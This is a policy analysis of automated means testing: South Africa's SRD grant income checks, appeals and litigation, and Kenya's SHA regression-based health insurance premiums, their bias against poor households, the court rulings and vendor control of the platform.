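Buhle Sibya lost the grant in January 2023 after receiving R1,000 towards her mother's burial. The application form asks how much money a person received in the last month, including gifts, so an applicant can declare such a deposit but has no place to add supporting documents. SASSA then runs its database and bank checks, and refuses the grant for that month because R1,000 is above the R624 limit.

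On appeal, the tribunal examines SASSA's records, the bank checks and the income databases, and takes 60 to 90 days to answer, according to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*. Each refused month needs its own appeal, so an applicant may have to appeal against the February and March refusals before hearing about January. If the appeal fails, the only remaining route is a High Court review, which is out of proportion to a dispute over R370.

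Herman van Eeden, counsel for SASSA and the Department of Social Development, described much the same procedure to the Supreme Court of Appeal. According to Roberts, he said that applicants learn why SASSA refused them and can correct their details on the relevant database, and that the tribunal then verifies the information it receives from the databases. This can help a man whom the unemployment fund still lists as employed, if the fund corrects its entry in time. It does nothing for Sibya, because no database records what a deposit was for, and repeating the check will produce the same total for January's deposits.

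That would explain why a few appeals succeeded but none of those about income did. A low success rate alone does not prove that the tribunal failed, because a careful tribunal would also reject most appeals if the original refusals were sound. But it is hard to believe that, among more than a million appeals a month, no one had received a loan or held money for a neighbour.

| Body | What it controlled | What it could do about a burial deposit |
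|---|---|---|
| Minister of Social Development | The definition of income, the threshold, the checks and the appeal rules | Exclude such deposits for everyone by amending the regulations |
| Finance minister and Treasury | The budget and, by Treasury's account, a veto over the regulations | Resist a definition that would cost more |
| SASSA | The checks and the first decision | Perhaps disregard the deposit, but in practice it counted all of them |
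| Banks | The account information and the monthly total | Report whether deposits exceeded R624 |
| Independent Tribunal | The appeal | Consider an explanation only if SASSA already had it |

On paper, the minister could have changed most of this, but Treasury had more influence than the regulations suggest. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026) cites Kelle Howson, a researcher at the institute, as saying that Treasury settled the budget first and that the department and SASSA then had to limit the number of recipients to fit it. In court, the department and SASSA left much of their defence to Treasury, which Twala called a total abdication of their responsibilities. Twala accepted that the finance minister must agree to the spending, but held that this role does not include telling the social development minister what regulations to make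 in order to reduce uptake.

### What the judge found

Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People stay on the unemployment, student aid and tax registers after their circumstances change, and SASSA refused applicants without checking whether their entries were still correct. The government argued that applicants should update their details. Twala called this "absurd", since the databases belong to the government, and struck down the regulation that allowed the database checks.

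The judge also struck down the bank check and rejected Treasury's claim that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably. The bank's program counts money regardless of its purpose, and some applicants share an account with relatives or have none. SASSA itself had called the check a blunt instrument in its reports. Twala noted that the check was "fully automated", but struck it down because of what the program counts and whom it excludes. A clerk applying the same rule to the same deposits by hand would have made the same mistakes. The judgment therefore gives little support to the idea that automated welfare decisions are unlawful in themselves. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, whose organisation later joined the case to argue for safeguards, also writes on allAfrica that automated decision-making is not inherently unlawful.

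The two checks could also contradict each other. A bank might report deposits of R100 for a woman whom the unemployment fund listed as employed. Under the April 2022 regulations, the bank's report would have prevailed. The later text that Twala quotes has no such rule, although the judge still describes the bank check as taking precedence. If it always did, SASSA should not have refused people with nearly empty accounts because of outdated database entries. Yet applicants swore that SASSA had refused them because of unemployment insurance or student aid they were not receiving.

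Twala objected that officials could settle these conflicts however they liked. Where constitutional rights are at stake, the judge wrote, it is impermissible to give officials "unfettered discretion". Human review therefore does not fix a bad program if the reviewer has no criteria for deciding. The final order does not rule separately on conflicts, presumably because the judge had struck down both checks.

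The main issue in the case was what counts as income. Twala declared that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means money that a person receives regularly, benefits from and has a legal right to. Under these definitions, a burial contribution, a loan from a cousin and maintenance paid for a child don't count.

Treasury objected that it would be senseless to ignore large loans and gifts, and that doing so could raise the cost of the grant by up to R60 billion a year. Twala dismissed the figure as speculative. But the objection to ignoring large loans and gifts has some force. A man whose brother gives him R5,000 every month has no legal right to the money, so he could still qualify under the judge's wording. A narrower definition might count regular gifts above some amount and ignore occasional ones.

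Twala also found that the government used these checks with the ulterior purpose of excluding eligible people to save money. There is good evidence of budget pressure, including the department's own explanation for introducing the bank test. But a government may reduce spending by tightening eligibility. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that Brickhill accepted this before the appeal court but argued that the government should do so openly, by changing the criteria. The findings about inaccurate checks do not depend on motive, so the appeal court could reject the finding about the government's purpose and still hold the checks unlawful.

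Twala did not mention POPIA, the data protection law, in the judgment and relied mainly on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance.

### A fresh appeal on new evidence

The government conceded in the High Court that its appeal process was too narrow. Twala said the replacement should be "a complete rehearing of and fresh determination on the merits". In such an appeal, the tribunal decides the case again and considers whatever the applicant can now prove. Under the existing rule, it can only decide whether SASSA reached the right answer from the information SASSA had.

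The legal change was tiny. Twala deleted the word "not" from the phrase "may not submit" in regulation 6(c), the rule on new evidence.

New evidence helps only if it can change the result under the rule the tribunal applies. If the tribunal counts every deposit as income, an undertaker's receipt is irrelevant. The receipt would matter under Twala's definitions, but also under the government's. According to GroundUp, Treasury told the appeal court that both terms cover whatever money an applicant has to live on that month. Money that an applicant passes on to an undertaker, or holds for a neighbour without a bank account, does not fit that description. The government could therefore admit new evidence without giving up its own definition or accepting that all gifts should be ignored.

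Before they went to court, the Institute for Economic Justice and its lawyers proposed a simple appeal in the institute's *IEJSERI Submission to DSD on SRD Amendments* (2022). People could show that a deposit was not personal income or that a database was out of date. Someone who disputed a tax or unemployment insurance entry could swear an affidavit, which SASSA would accept as proof in the meantime. Those who gave false information might lose access to the grant for a period. Successful appellants would be paid from the date of their original application, which matters when an appeal can take three months.

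People can easily lie in an affidavit, and a R370 payment is too small to justify much investigation. But requiring documents would exclude many honest applicants, because people rarely write a contract when they borrow R300 from a sister. For small amounts, accepting a sworn explanation and checking a random sample seems more sensible than demanding documents from everyone.

The tribunal would also need to work differently. For other grants, regulations in the Government Gazette (2011) provided for panels chaired by a lawyer, with a member of civil society and, in disability cases, a doctor. Such panels could not hear a million cases a month. A single trained reviewer could decide whether a deposit was a loan and refer only unusual cases to a panel.

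Treasury argued that the wider appeal would also resolve several other complaints, including wrongful refusals and conflicts between the two checks. Twala disagreed because people who need the money for food could not wait that long between application and appeal. The order therefore changed the first decision as well, striking down both checks and adding the words "or at the offices of the Agency" to the rule on online applications. It also gave the government four months to produce plans for raising the grant and the threshold, and for paying approved applicants on time. Each month, between 10% and 15% of approved applicants were going unpaid.

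### The government's appeal

None of this has taken effect. Twala gave the government permission to appeal on 18 March 2025. The applicants wanted to limit the appeal to certain orders, but the judge allowed it against the whole judgment, reasoning that a partial appeal would cause delay. Under section 18 of the *Superior Courts Act* (2013), published by Acts Online, an appeal suspends a final order unless a court finds exceptional circumstances. A ruling published by LawLibrary confirms that the suspension covers the entire order.

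The ban on new evidence therefore remains in force along with everything else, even though the government had conceded the point. The minister can still amend the regulation voluntarily during the suspension, and had already amended the grant's rules in March 2024, while the case was under way. Deleting one word would have taken little drafting, but the staff to read the evidence would have cost a good deal more.

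The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp, van Eeden said about 15 million people were on the grant's system and warned that replacing the automated process with one requiring human intervention would lead to "administrative paralysis". Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". Gilbert Marcus, counsel for Treasury, pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. Brickhill replied that SASSA had only piloted the kiosks at some offices, according to Roberts.

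Brickhill also argued that in-person applications would be an added option for the minority who cannot apply online, and that the order on in-person applications affected only new grant applicants. The applicants in the case put that minority at roughly 14% of eligible people, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). SASSA already accepts applications for other grants at its offices, although it says it would need more premises and staff to do the same for this one.

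This answers the government on how people apply, but not on how SASSA decides. An official can type in a form at the counter, and the software can process it from there. The orders striking down the bank and database checks are much more disruptive, because the regulations would then leave SASSA with only the applicant's declaration and a questionnaire. Treasury warned of a high risk of fraud and asked the appeal court for at least 12 months' grace if the government loses. That delay seems reasonable for the checks. Judge Van der Schyff allowed Home Affairs the same period over blocked identity numbers, while Twala's order gives SASSA none. There is less reason to delay the rule on new evidence, since the tribunal could start accepting such evidence without switching off any check.

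The applicants had also proposed a less drastic order to the High Court. SASSA would have had six months to report on how it would fix the bank check, and would have disregarded the check's results until the court was satisfied. Twala did not need this option after striking down the check.

A third argument came from the Global Center on AI Governance, which the appeal court admitted as a friend of the court (an outside party that assists the judges). Gaertner reports in *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* that the Centre for Applied Legal Studies at the University of the Witwatersrand represented the center. Its counsel, Letlhogonolo Mokgoroane, argued that an automated decision about "survival support" requires individual reasons that the applicant can understand, and that a bare online rejection does not meet the Constitution's requirements. The center also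 invoked POPIA. The text of section 71 contains no right to human intervention, although the center's lawyers write in Daily Maverick that it guarantees one. Their constitutional argument is stronger because it applies even if the bank's sum is not a "profile" and even if a person signs the refusal.

The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to allAfrica. The government has extended the grant until March 2028. The dispute has delayed the permanent income support policy that would replace the grant. The department's deputy minister told Parliament that Treasury had "insisted" on waiting for the ruling before the policy could go further. Applicants whose deposits exceed R624 still face the monthly check and the restricted appeal.

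### How many officials human review would take

A rough calculation can test Van Eeden's warning. If each official has 140 working hours a month for reviewing cases, SASSA would need about 8,900 officials to spend five minutes on each of 15 million monthly checks, a total of 1.25 million hours. If 3% of the checks were contested and officials reviewed only those, about 1,070 officials could spend 20 minutes on each of the 450,000 cases.

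But 3% may be too low. Brickhill's figure of a million appeals a month is closer to 7% of the people on the system, which would raise the number to about 2,400.

| What officials review | Cases a month | Minutes per case | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every monthly check | 15 million | 5 | 8,900 |
| A contested 3% | 450,000 | 20 | 1,070 |
| Every appeal at the current rate | 1 million | 20 | 2,400 |
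| Every appeal, if SASSA ran its checks every three months | 333,000 | 20 | 790 |

The government is therefore right about universal review. It would need an enormous staff, and much of it would be review in name only, because five minutes is too short to find out what a deposit was for. But fresh appeals and in-person applications don't require anyone to review all 15 million cases.

These estimates leave out managers, offices and training, and 20 minutes may be too short if a reviewer has to telephone someone. The number of appeals could also change. More people would appeal if they had a real chance of winning, while those who won might stop lodging a new appeal every month.

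The cost looks manageable against the grant as a whole. If each official cost R25,000 a month, 2,400 of them would cost about R720 million a year, or 2% of the roughly R35 billion that the grant cost in Treasury's 2025 figures. But each appeal would cost about R60 to review, and each concerns a single R370 payment. Unless about one appeal in six succeeded, SASSA would spend more on reviews than successful applicants received for the month in dispute.

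Reviewers could reduce this cost by making decisions that last. If a woman proves that the R700 she receives each month is maintenance for her child, SASSA could record that and ignore matching deposits until her circumstances change. The Institute for Economic Justice also proposed in 2022 that SASSA verify applicants every three months. If appeals fell in proportion, about 790 officials could handle them. With less frequent checks, SASSA would pay some people for a month or two after they found work, and the government would have to weigh those payments against the cost of refusing and rehearing the same people every month.

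## Power over the formula: Kenya's health insurance means test

South Africa's tribunal hears distress grant appeals under an income rule that it cannot change. In Kenya, a similar rule is a statistical formula that officials and consultants designed in 2023 and 2024. Their choices largely determined what millions of households would pay for public health insurance before any household had registered. An official who later reviews one family's bill has far less influence.

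Peris Nduta washes other people's clothes near the Dandora rubbish dump in Nairobi. The Elephant, a Kenyan online publication, reported that she put off registering for the insurance until she fell and badly broke her leg. One of her sons helped her answer the questionnaire at a public hospital, and the formula set her premium at KSh 650 a month. She had to pay a year in advance, KSh 7,800 (about $60), to get the operation. Her friends raised less than half of that. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later, and she has not been able to afford further payments or aftercare.

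### How the formula sets a premium

The Social Health Authority (SHA) runs the insurance scheme, which replaced an older national fund in October 2024. Informal workers could join the old fund voluntarily for a flat KSh 500 a month. Every household must now register and pay 2.75% of its income, with a minimum of KSh 300 a month. Employers deduct the money from salaries, but about 83% of Kenya's workers are in the informal economy and have no payslip. SHA estimates their income with a proxy means test.

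According to Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya*, the test is a linear regression with 43 variables, such as the roofing material, the type of toilet, whether the family owns a bicycle and the sex of the household head. SHA fitted it to a 2021 government survey of about 17,000 households, which recorded both these traits and each household's consumption, the value of the goods and services it used. The formula has this form:

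log(consumption per person) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₃*x*₄₃

Each *x* is an answer on the form and each *b* is the weight the regression gave it. Towns and rural areas have separate sets of weights. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of consumption, each answer raises or lowers the estimate by a percentage. Owning a radio therefore adds more shillings to a richer household's estimate than to a poorer one's. In an example from Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), owning a phone adds KSh 2,970 to a rural family's estimated monthly income. At the 2.75% contribution rate, this adds about KSh 82 to the family's monthly payment.

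The law bases contributions on income, but the formula predicts consumption. Wealthier households usually save part of their income, so the test would undercharge many of them even if it predicted consumption perfectly. Salaried workers contribute based on their gross pay. The petitioners in *Mweresa & 3 others v Social Health Authority & another* (2025), a High Court case, argued that this was discriminatory because the test assesses other households only on what they have left after meeting their obligations.

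The test also identifies households that need the government's help to pay, so an overestimate can cost a very poor family its whole subsidy as well as a few hundred shillings a month.

### Why it overcharges poor households

Suppose two rural families give identical answers to all 43 questions, but one had a good harvest and the other lost its crop. The formula gives both the same estimate. Least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, minimizes the total squared error, so it puts the estimate between the two. The family that lost its crop pays too much and the other pays too little.

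The size of this effect depends on R², the share of the variation in log consumption that the formula explains. Let *y* be how far a household's true log consumption is from the average, and *p* how far its predicted value is. A least-squares fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the covariance of *p* and *y* equals the variance of *p*. Dividing that by the variance of *y* gives the slope of the line relating predictions to true values, and this ratio is also the definition of R². On average, then:

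*p* = R² × *y*

Lighthouse Reports put R² at 0.46 for rural households. A rural household that consumes about 37% as much as a typical one is one log unit below the average, but the formula predicts only 0.46 units below. The 0.54-unit gap means the formula overestimates the household's consumption by a factor of e^0.54, or about 1.7. In towns, where R² is 0.66, the factor is about 1.4.

The table applies the rural figure to three invented households of the same size. The last column shows what would happen if SHA kept the formula but reduced every estimate by 30%.

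| Household | True monthly consumption (KSh) | Correct premium (KSh) | Average estimate (KSh) | Premium charged (KSh) | Premium after a 30% cut (KSh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11,000 | 303 | 18,900 | 521 | 365 |
| Typical | 30,000 | 825 | 30,000 | 825 | 578 |
| Well-off | 81,500 | 2,243 | 47,500 | 1,307 | 915 |

The cut brings the poor household's premium much closer to the correct one, but SHA would collect 30% less from the three households together. No uniform cut or increase can correct all three premiums. The formula would need information that separates households better, such as whether a household has lost a crop, which the questions about roofs and radios don't cover.

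SHA could still truthfully say that the formula is right on average, because among rural households that receive the same estimate, some are richer than the estimate and some are poorer, and the errors roughly cancel out. But most households that actually live on KSh 11,000 a month receive estimates that are too high. The second comparison matters more for judging whether the scheme treats poor people fairly, because undercharging richer families does not help poor families pay their premiums.

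### Rebuilding the formula

The government published the formula in the Kenya Gazette in March 2024, but described the variables only as household and individual indicators. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored, an investigative newsroom in Nairobi, formally requested the variables and weights. SHA did not respond until the newsroom complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered SHA to answer. In November SHA disclosed the variables, the form of the regression and the survey behind it, but withheld the weights. The Ombudsman could require SHA to explain the formula, but not to change it.

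Africa Uncensored and Lighthouse Reports, working with The Guardian, then obtained the survey and estimated the weights themselves. They fitted one regression to 80% of the urban households and another to 80% of the rural households, and used them to predict the consumption of the remaining 20% in each group. The survey had also measured what those households consumed, so the reporters could check each prediction.

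The rebuilt formula overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and was about right for 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest. Of the households in the poorest two-fifths, it placed 39% above that group. Of those in the poorest quarter, it placed more than half too high.

The 39% figure is an exclusion error rate. It counts households that the formula puts on the wrong side of a line, so it is an imperfect measure of overcharging. A family just below the line counts as an error if the formula puts it just above, even though its premium is nearly right. A destitute family whose consumption the formula doubles does not count if the doubled figure is still below the line.

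The formula was more likely to misclassify poor households as non-poor if they had traits that usually go with having money, such as electricity, a head who had finished secondary school or a home in a richer county. It was also more likely to misclassify poor households made up mostly of women. In one surveyed household in Murang'a County, an elderly farmer and his wife sometimes skip meals. They have a covered toilet and a radio, and he once completed a year of vocational school. The rebuilt formula would set their premium at more than 2.5 times the correct amount.

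The reporters did not have SHA's weights, and SHA may have cleaned the data or adjusted the results in ways it did not disclose. Their test of the formula also used answers collected by survey staff, whereas people registering for insurance mostly describe their own homes and may get details wrong or leave out items such as a television. These differences could change the percentages a good deal but are unlikely to remove the basic pattern, which follows from the regression itself. Kenya's formula is not unusually inaccurate. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for the Australian aid agency in which similar tests in four countries missed between 44% and 71% of poor households. The investigation did not compare the means test with other ways of setting premiums.

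### Choosing which mistakes to make

David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on the formula's early design for Palladium, a consultancy that advised the health ministry with American aid money. Khaoya told the reporters that the designers knew the formula would misjudge people and had to decide which errors to prefer. They could protect poor households and let more rich ones underpay, or make sure rich households paid and overcharge more of the poor. Khaoya said the government chose the second option.

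Khaoya's reason was that a rich person who gets a low bill "will never own up", while a poor person who gets a high one can appeal and have it corrected. This is a serious argument, because if the government can learn about only one kind of error, it makes some sense to commit that kind and then fix it.

But the argument depends on poor people appealing, and it is easier for them not to pay. The Elephant reported that only about 5 million of the more than 20 million people registered pay regularly. Many may have other reasons, but a family that can afford KSh 300 and is billed KSh 650 may well pay nothing. SHA then loses the KSh 300 and the family loses its cover, but SHA does not learn from either that the estimate was wrong. Overcharging can also bring in less money than projected. One engineer who helped build the model recalled that, when revenue projections came in, the government asked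 whether it could have "a higher yield".

IDinsight, an international consultancy that SHA had hired to evaluate the model, also warned the government. In a report finished days before the launch on 1 October 2024, it called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey contained too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and several economic shocks had hit Kenyans since the fieldwork. IDinsight thought the model was very likely to miscalculate poor households' contributions unless SHA obtained new data. No such national data existed, so it advised SHA to manage the risks in the short term and give people a way to contest their premiums. One source told the reporters that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had also raised concerns.

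IDinsight also proposed a replacement that would first sort households into low, middle and high incomes, then use a separate model to place them in a narrower band. Fixed rules would override some results, for example by moving every household whose head was retired or out of work to a band of KSh 5,000 to 10,000. IDinsight estimated that this would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%, but did not guarantee better results overall.

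When Lighthouse Reports rebuilt this version, it put 47% of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the simple regression. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to IDinsight, because the reporters tested both versions on the 2021 survey, which IDinsight considered out of date. IDinsight had collected newer data. Still, neither version placed much more than half of poor households correctly, so choosing between them mattered less than deciding to charge people based on such estimates at all.

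It is unclear which version SHA uses. IDinsight says it delivered its code to the health ministry by the end of September 2024, but SHA described the simple regression when it answered the newsrooms more than a year later.

The Cabinet Secretary for Health (the health minister) sets the contribution rate by regulation in consultation with SHA. The published formula does not list the weights, so SHA can probably change them without a new regulation. It could correct a bad weight quickly, but it could also raise thousands of bills without Parliament or the public noticing.

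### SHA's defence

SHA replied to the investigation in May 2026, and Nairobi Leo's *SHA Responds to Africa Uncensored Documentary on MTI System* quotes the reply at length. SHA argued that the old fund was much less fair, because an informal worker earning KSh 10,000 a month paid 5% of their income while someone earning KSh 1 million paid 0.17%. It pointed to Colombia's and Indonesia's use of proxy means tests. It also said that it groups households into bands and charges each household the lowest rate in its band, to protect people whose income the model overestimates.

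If SHA does this, it overcharges fewer of the poorest households than the reporters' 80%, because they tested the formula without the bands. How much a household gains depends on the width of the bands. A household the formula puts at KSh 29,000 gains a lot if its band starts at KSh 20,000 but little if it starts at KSh 28,000.

SHA also released figures on the bills, which Nyambura (2026) reported in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*. According to those figures, SHA had assessed 92% of informal-sector households at KSh 850 a month or less. This included 45% of informal-sector households that owed between KSh 300 and 500, and 47% that owed between KSh 501 and 850.

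These figures show that very high premiums are rare, but not that the premiums are right. A family that should pay KSh 300 and owes KSh 800 is part of the 92%. Grace, a health volunteer who registers people in some of Nairobi's poorest settlements, told the reporters that most of them are assigned a premium of KSh 650, which corresponds to an income of about KSh 23,600 a month. A formula that pulls every estimate towards the middle would also place few households at the top of the scale.

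The comparison with the old fund is also weaker than SHA suggests. By its own figures, more than half of informal households now owe more than the old flat fee of KSh 500. The worker in SHA's example, who earns KSh 10,000, would pay 3% of income at the minimum premium but 6.5% at KSh 650, compared with 5% under the old fee.

### Appealing against a prediction

Grace is one of about 100,000 community health promoters, government volunteers who provide basic care. She sits with families and helps them enter their answers on a phone, and the system returns the premium. She can see that a family is struggling to eat, but she has no authority to change the premium. She can influence only the answers, and SHA told the newsrooms that it tries to take some of them directly from government databases.

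A family that disagrees with its premium has to appeal. SHA said in its statement that the means-testing software has an appeals function and that any member can request a review and will get a prompt reply. It also promised shorter review times, more ways to appeal and, for some disputes, alternatives to the statutory review. SHA did not say who decides these appeals or what evidence they consider. It also did not say how many people had appealed or how many had won, which would be the best test of Khaoya's argument that appeals would correct the formula's mistakes.

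The evidence matters because people can appeal for two different reasons. If a volunteer recorded a tiled roof and the family has an iron one, a reviewer can correct the answer and run the formula again. But the farmer in Murang'a does own a radio and did go to vocational school, so a second run would produce the same premium. He objects that the formula produces a wrong estimate from correct answers, and his appeal can succeed only if the reviewer is allowed to set that estimate aside.

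The law may not allow that. As the *Mweresa* judgment summarises them, the regulations charge a household on its income "as determined by a means testing tool". SHA could argue that a household's income is legally whatever the tool produces, in which case a correctly completed form can never lead to a wrong premium. The better reading is that the tool measures an income that exists independently of it. SHA's own invitation to appeal supports this reading, since it is addressed to members whose contribution "does not reflect their reality".

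If the premium counts as a solely automated decision, the farmer could also ask for a human decision under section 35 of the Data Protection Act, but that section does not say how an official should estimate his income.

A reviewer could ask what the family ate last week, how many days its members worked and what the harvest brought in. A volunteer like Grace could confirm some of this. But Kenya's experience suggests caution. A process evaluation led by Maritim (2026) examined an earlier programme that paid for poor families' health insurance, in which counties took over much of the selection. The counties used different methods and relied on community health workers with few resources, and some poor families missed out. An earlier subsidy scheme, in which the labour ministry identified beneficiaries, did worse, with about 65% of them coming from the wealthiest groups. People interviewed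 for the evaluation still worried that SHA's formula would exclude poor people and miss what communities understand by poverty.

SHA could make appeals easier by explaining each premium. This is straightforward with a linear regression, because each answer has its own weight. The bill could list how much the family's electricity, phone and schooling each added to the estimate. The family could then spot a wrong answer, and a reviewer could see which correct answer had distorted the estimate.

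### Correcting cases and correcting the rule

Suppose the test covers 10 million households and the reporters' 39% error rate holds. About 1.56 million of the poorest 4 million would then have estimates that were too high. If one in ten of these households appealed and every appeal succeeded, SHA would correct 156,000 premiums and leave about 1.4 million unchanged.

Staffing is less of an obstacle than it was for South Africa's grant, because SHA does not reassess people every month. At 20 minutes a case, about 310 officials could review all 1.56 million in a year. The difficulty is getting the right people to appeal. Someone who is ill, struggles to read the form or doesn't know that the formula counts a radio as evidence of wealth is unlikely to appeal.

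A change to the formula reaches all of these households without their having to ask. If SHA charged the minimum to everyone whose estimate fell below a certain level, many poor families would pay less from the next bill. But so would some better-off families whose estimates are too low, and the government would have to find the missing money elsewhere. A new formula would also be wrong about some individuals. It would not have got Nduta her operation on the day she needed it, whereas an official with the power to accept KSh 300 a month could have.

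Appeals can help SHA improve the formula if someone collects the results. If retired people won most of their appeals, for example, SHA could adopt a rule for all retired people, much as IDinsight proposed, and test whether it reduces errors overall. The official who hears the appeals would need a way to report the pattern, and someone with authority over the formula would have to act on it. The authorities received the consultants' report before the launch but still went ahead.

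### The High Court's judgment of March 2026

The courts could have stopped the scheme before it began. In July 2024 three High Court judges ruled that the Act creating it was unconstitutional because the public had not had a proper say. The Court of Appeal suspended that ruling on 20 September, which let the government launch the scheme on 1 October. In June 2025 Judge Mwita struck out the *Mweresa* petition, which challenged the means-tested contributions among other things, and left the validity of the regulations to an earlier case by Senator Okiya Omtatah and two other activists, Eliud Matindi and Magare Gikenyi.

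In March 2026, Judge Bahati Mwamuye ruled on a petition by the same three people. Gitonga (2026) reported in *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules* that the judge found the launch unconstitutional and a violation of the rights to health and dignity, because the government had started the scheme before the administration and technology were ready. Hospitals could not process claims, and some patients went without dialysis or cancer treatment.

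Judge Mwamuye refused to cancel the scheme. More than 18.7 million people had registered, and the judge warned that cancellation could seriously disrupt health care. People Daily's *High Court rules SHIF is legal but points out rollout irregularities* (2026) quotes Mwamuye as saying that constitutional cases require "prudence in remedy". The judge also left the contract for the scheme's technology in place and issued a structural interdict, an order that keeps a programme running while the government repairs it and reports to the court.

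The order gave the health ministry, SHA and the Treasury 90 days to file a plan and required quarterly progress reports for the following year. The plan had to ensure that nobody is refused emergency or life-saving treatment and introduce "fair and effective" means testing for people without salaries. allAfrica reported that the judge also required a clear and accessible complaints mechanism.

The press accounts do not mention any finding that the formula overcharged poor people. The violations they describe came from the hurried launch, and Mwamuye upheld the scheme's main regulations. The order for fair means testing therefore gives the government considerable freedom. It could refit the model with new data, lower the estimates for poor households or argue that the bands already make the test fair. The complaints mechanism may not help with premiums, because Capital FM's *What the High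 Court ruling on SHIF and IHITS means for Kenyans* (2026) describes it as a system for patients, which could mean people whom a hospital has turned away.

The judge could use the progress reports to make the order more demanding. The newsrooms published their findings about six weeks after the judgment, so the petitioners can now ask the government to respond to them. A useful report would give the share of poor households that SHA overcharges, based on a new sample of households with measured consumption, and the number of appeals and their results. Without such figures, the court would have to rely on SHA's assurance that the test had become fairer.

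The plan was due in mid-June 2026. There appears to be no public report that the government filed it, but the order required the government only to file the plan in court and serve it on the parties, so it may have done so without publicity. In May, SHA promised simpler and faster appeals, which may be part of its response.

Another petitioner, Francis Awino, asked the High Court in Kiambu to stop the scheme's expansion. allAfrica's *Petition Questions Healthcare Financing Framework in Kenya* (2026) reports Awino's argument that public bodies are collecting premiums and processing claims without clear legal authority. In June Mwamuye transferred what appears to be the same petition to the court's Milimani division in Nairobi, where similar questions were already pending, according to Capital FM's *High Court Transfers SHA Constitutional Petition to Milimani Division* (2026). Awino's case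 concerns SHA's power to run the insurance and does not specifically challenge the formula.

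## Control held by contractors, funders and other departments

An agency can have full legal responsibility for software that its own staff cannot change. Kenya's insurance formula gave Florence, an unemployed mother in Nairobi, a premium of KSh 6,600 a year. Her appeal failed because the premium was below the minimum that people may dispute, according to HapaKenya's *The SHA AI algorithm overcharges the poor while undercharging the rich* (2026), a summary of the newsrooms' investigation. If the managers of the Social Health Authority (SHA) agreed that this minimum was too high, how soon Florence could appeal would depend on who could change the number in the software.

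Legal authority over a system is the recognised power to decide what it should do. Practical control is the ability to make it do that, and it usually takes:

- administrator access, meaning accounts that let a person change settings as well as view them
- the source code or, for machine learning, the model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), for changes that no setting covers
- the data, in a form that another system can read
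- logs of what the software did and who changed it
- staff who know which setting to change and what else the change will affect
- a contract that lets the agency order a change, or leave

An agency can manage without some of these. A ministry doesn't need to own its word processor's code to decide what its letters say. Owning the code matters more when the agency needs something the supplier never built, since the contract then determines how long the change takes and what it costs.

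### How Kenya bought its health platform

SHA's software runs on a platform of 43 linked systems that a consortium is building for KSh 104.8 billion (about $800 million). Its members are Safaricom (Kenya's largest telephone company), Konvergenz Network Solutions and Apeiro (a company registered in the United Arab Emirates). According to Nation, Apeiro's share is 59.55% and Safaricom's is 22.56%, although people usually call the consortium Safaricom-led.

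The health ministry chose the consortium without open competition, using the "specially permitted" procedure. Parliament added this procedure to procurement law in 2017, according to the Supreme Court of Kenya's judgment in *Okoiti v Portside Freight Terminals Limited & 12 others* (2025). The Auditor-General considered the selection a breach of the constitutional requirement for fair and competitive procurement, and noted that the purchase was not in the ministry's procurement plan.

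Judge Mwamuye was more lenient in the March 2026 judgment on the insurance scheme and let the contract stand. According to allAfrica, the judge accepted that the Treasury had approved the procedure and that the ministry had gone through the required stages, from requesting proposals to signing. But the judge warned that the procedure is "not a license for opacity" and found that the ministry had not properly documented its reasons for limiting competition. The petitioners alleged fraud because of discrepancies in the contract's value, but Mwamuye said they needed proof, not just suspicion. Mwamuye was stricter in another case, striking down the tax authority's contract for a system that traces taxed goods, according to Eastleigh Voice's *High court nullifies KRA's track-and-trace system tender over illegal, flawed procurement*.

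The judgment concerned how the government bought the platform, and the press accounts mention no finding about who can alter it. According to *Kenya's newly appointed Digital Health Agency Chairperson visits PATH Kenya offices* (Chiumia, 2024), the Digital Health Agency has the legal mandate to develop and maintain Kenya's health information system. The agency had a chairperson by April 2024, but the judge found that it was not operational when the ministry bought the platform. This helps explain the contract's terms, because the agency that now has custody of the platform was in no position to negotiate them.

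### What the auditor found

The most detailed public account of the contract is in the *Report of the Auditor-General on State Department for Medical Services*, which Auditor-General Nancy Gathungu signed in December 2024. The consortium hosts the system, and health workers connect to it over the internet. The consortium also keeps ownership of the system, its components and all the intellectual property, and only the infrastructure passes to the government.

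In August 2026 President William Ruto denied that there was a KSh 104 billion contract and said that investors owned the equipment while the state paid for services, according to The Standard's *Ruto denies Sh104bn SHA technology contract*. The auditor had examined a contract at almost exactly that price. The dispute seems to be partly about what the figure means, because the government's spokesperson later called it the consortium's own investment over ten years. Ruto's statement about the equipment is also consistent with the audit if the infrastructure is transferred later.

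Gathungu's report says that the contract prohibits the State Department from developing a competing system. But the clause it quotes is narrower, barring the government from using its access to the platform "in order to build a product or service which competes with the system". Under that wording, the ministry could commission a replacement from people who had never used the platform. However, engineers normally plan a replacement by studying the old system closely, and the consortium could object to that. Arbitrators would then decide the dispute under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration.

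Gathungu later told members of Parliament that "the vendor is still in control of the system", according to People Daily's *Auditor shines fresh light on Kenya's opaque deals*. That is a reasonable summary of the terms on hosting and ownership, but those terms don't show that the consortium can refuse a change the government orders, and the audit mentions no clause on such orders.

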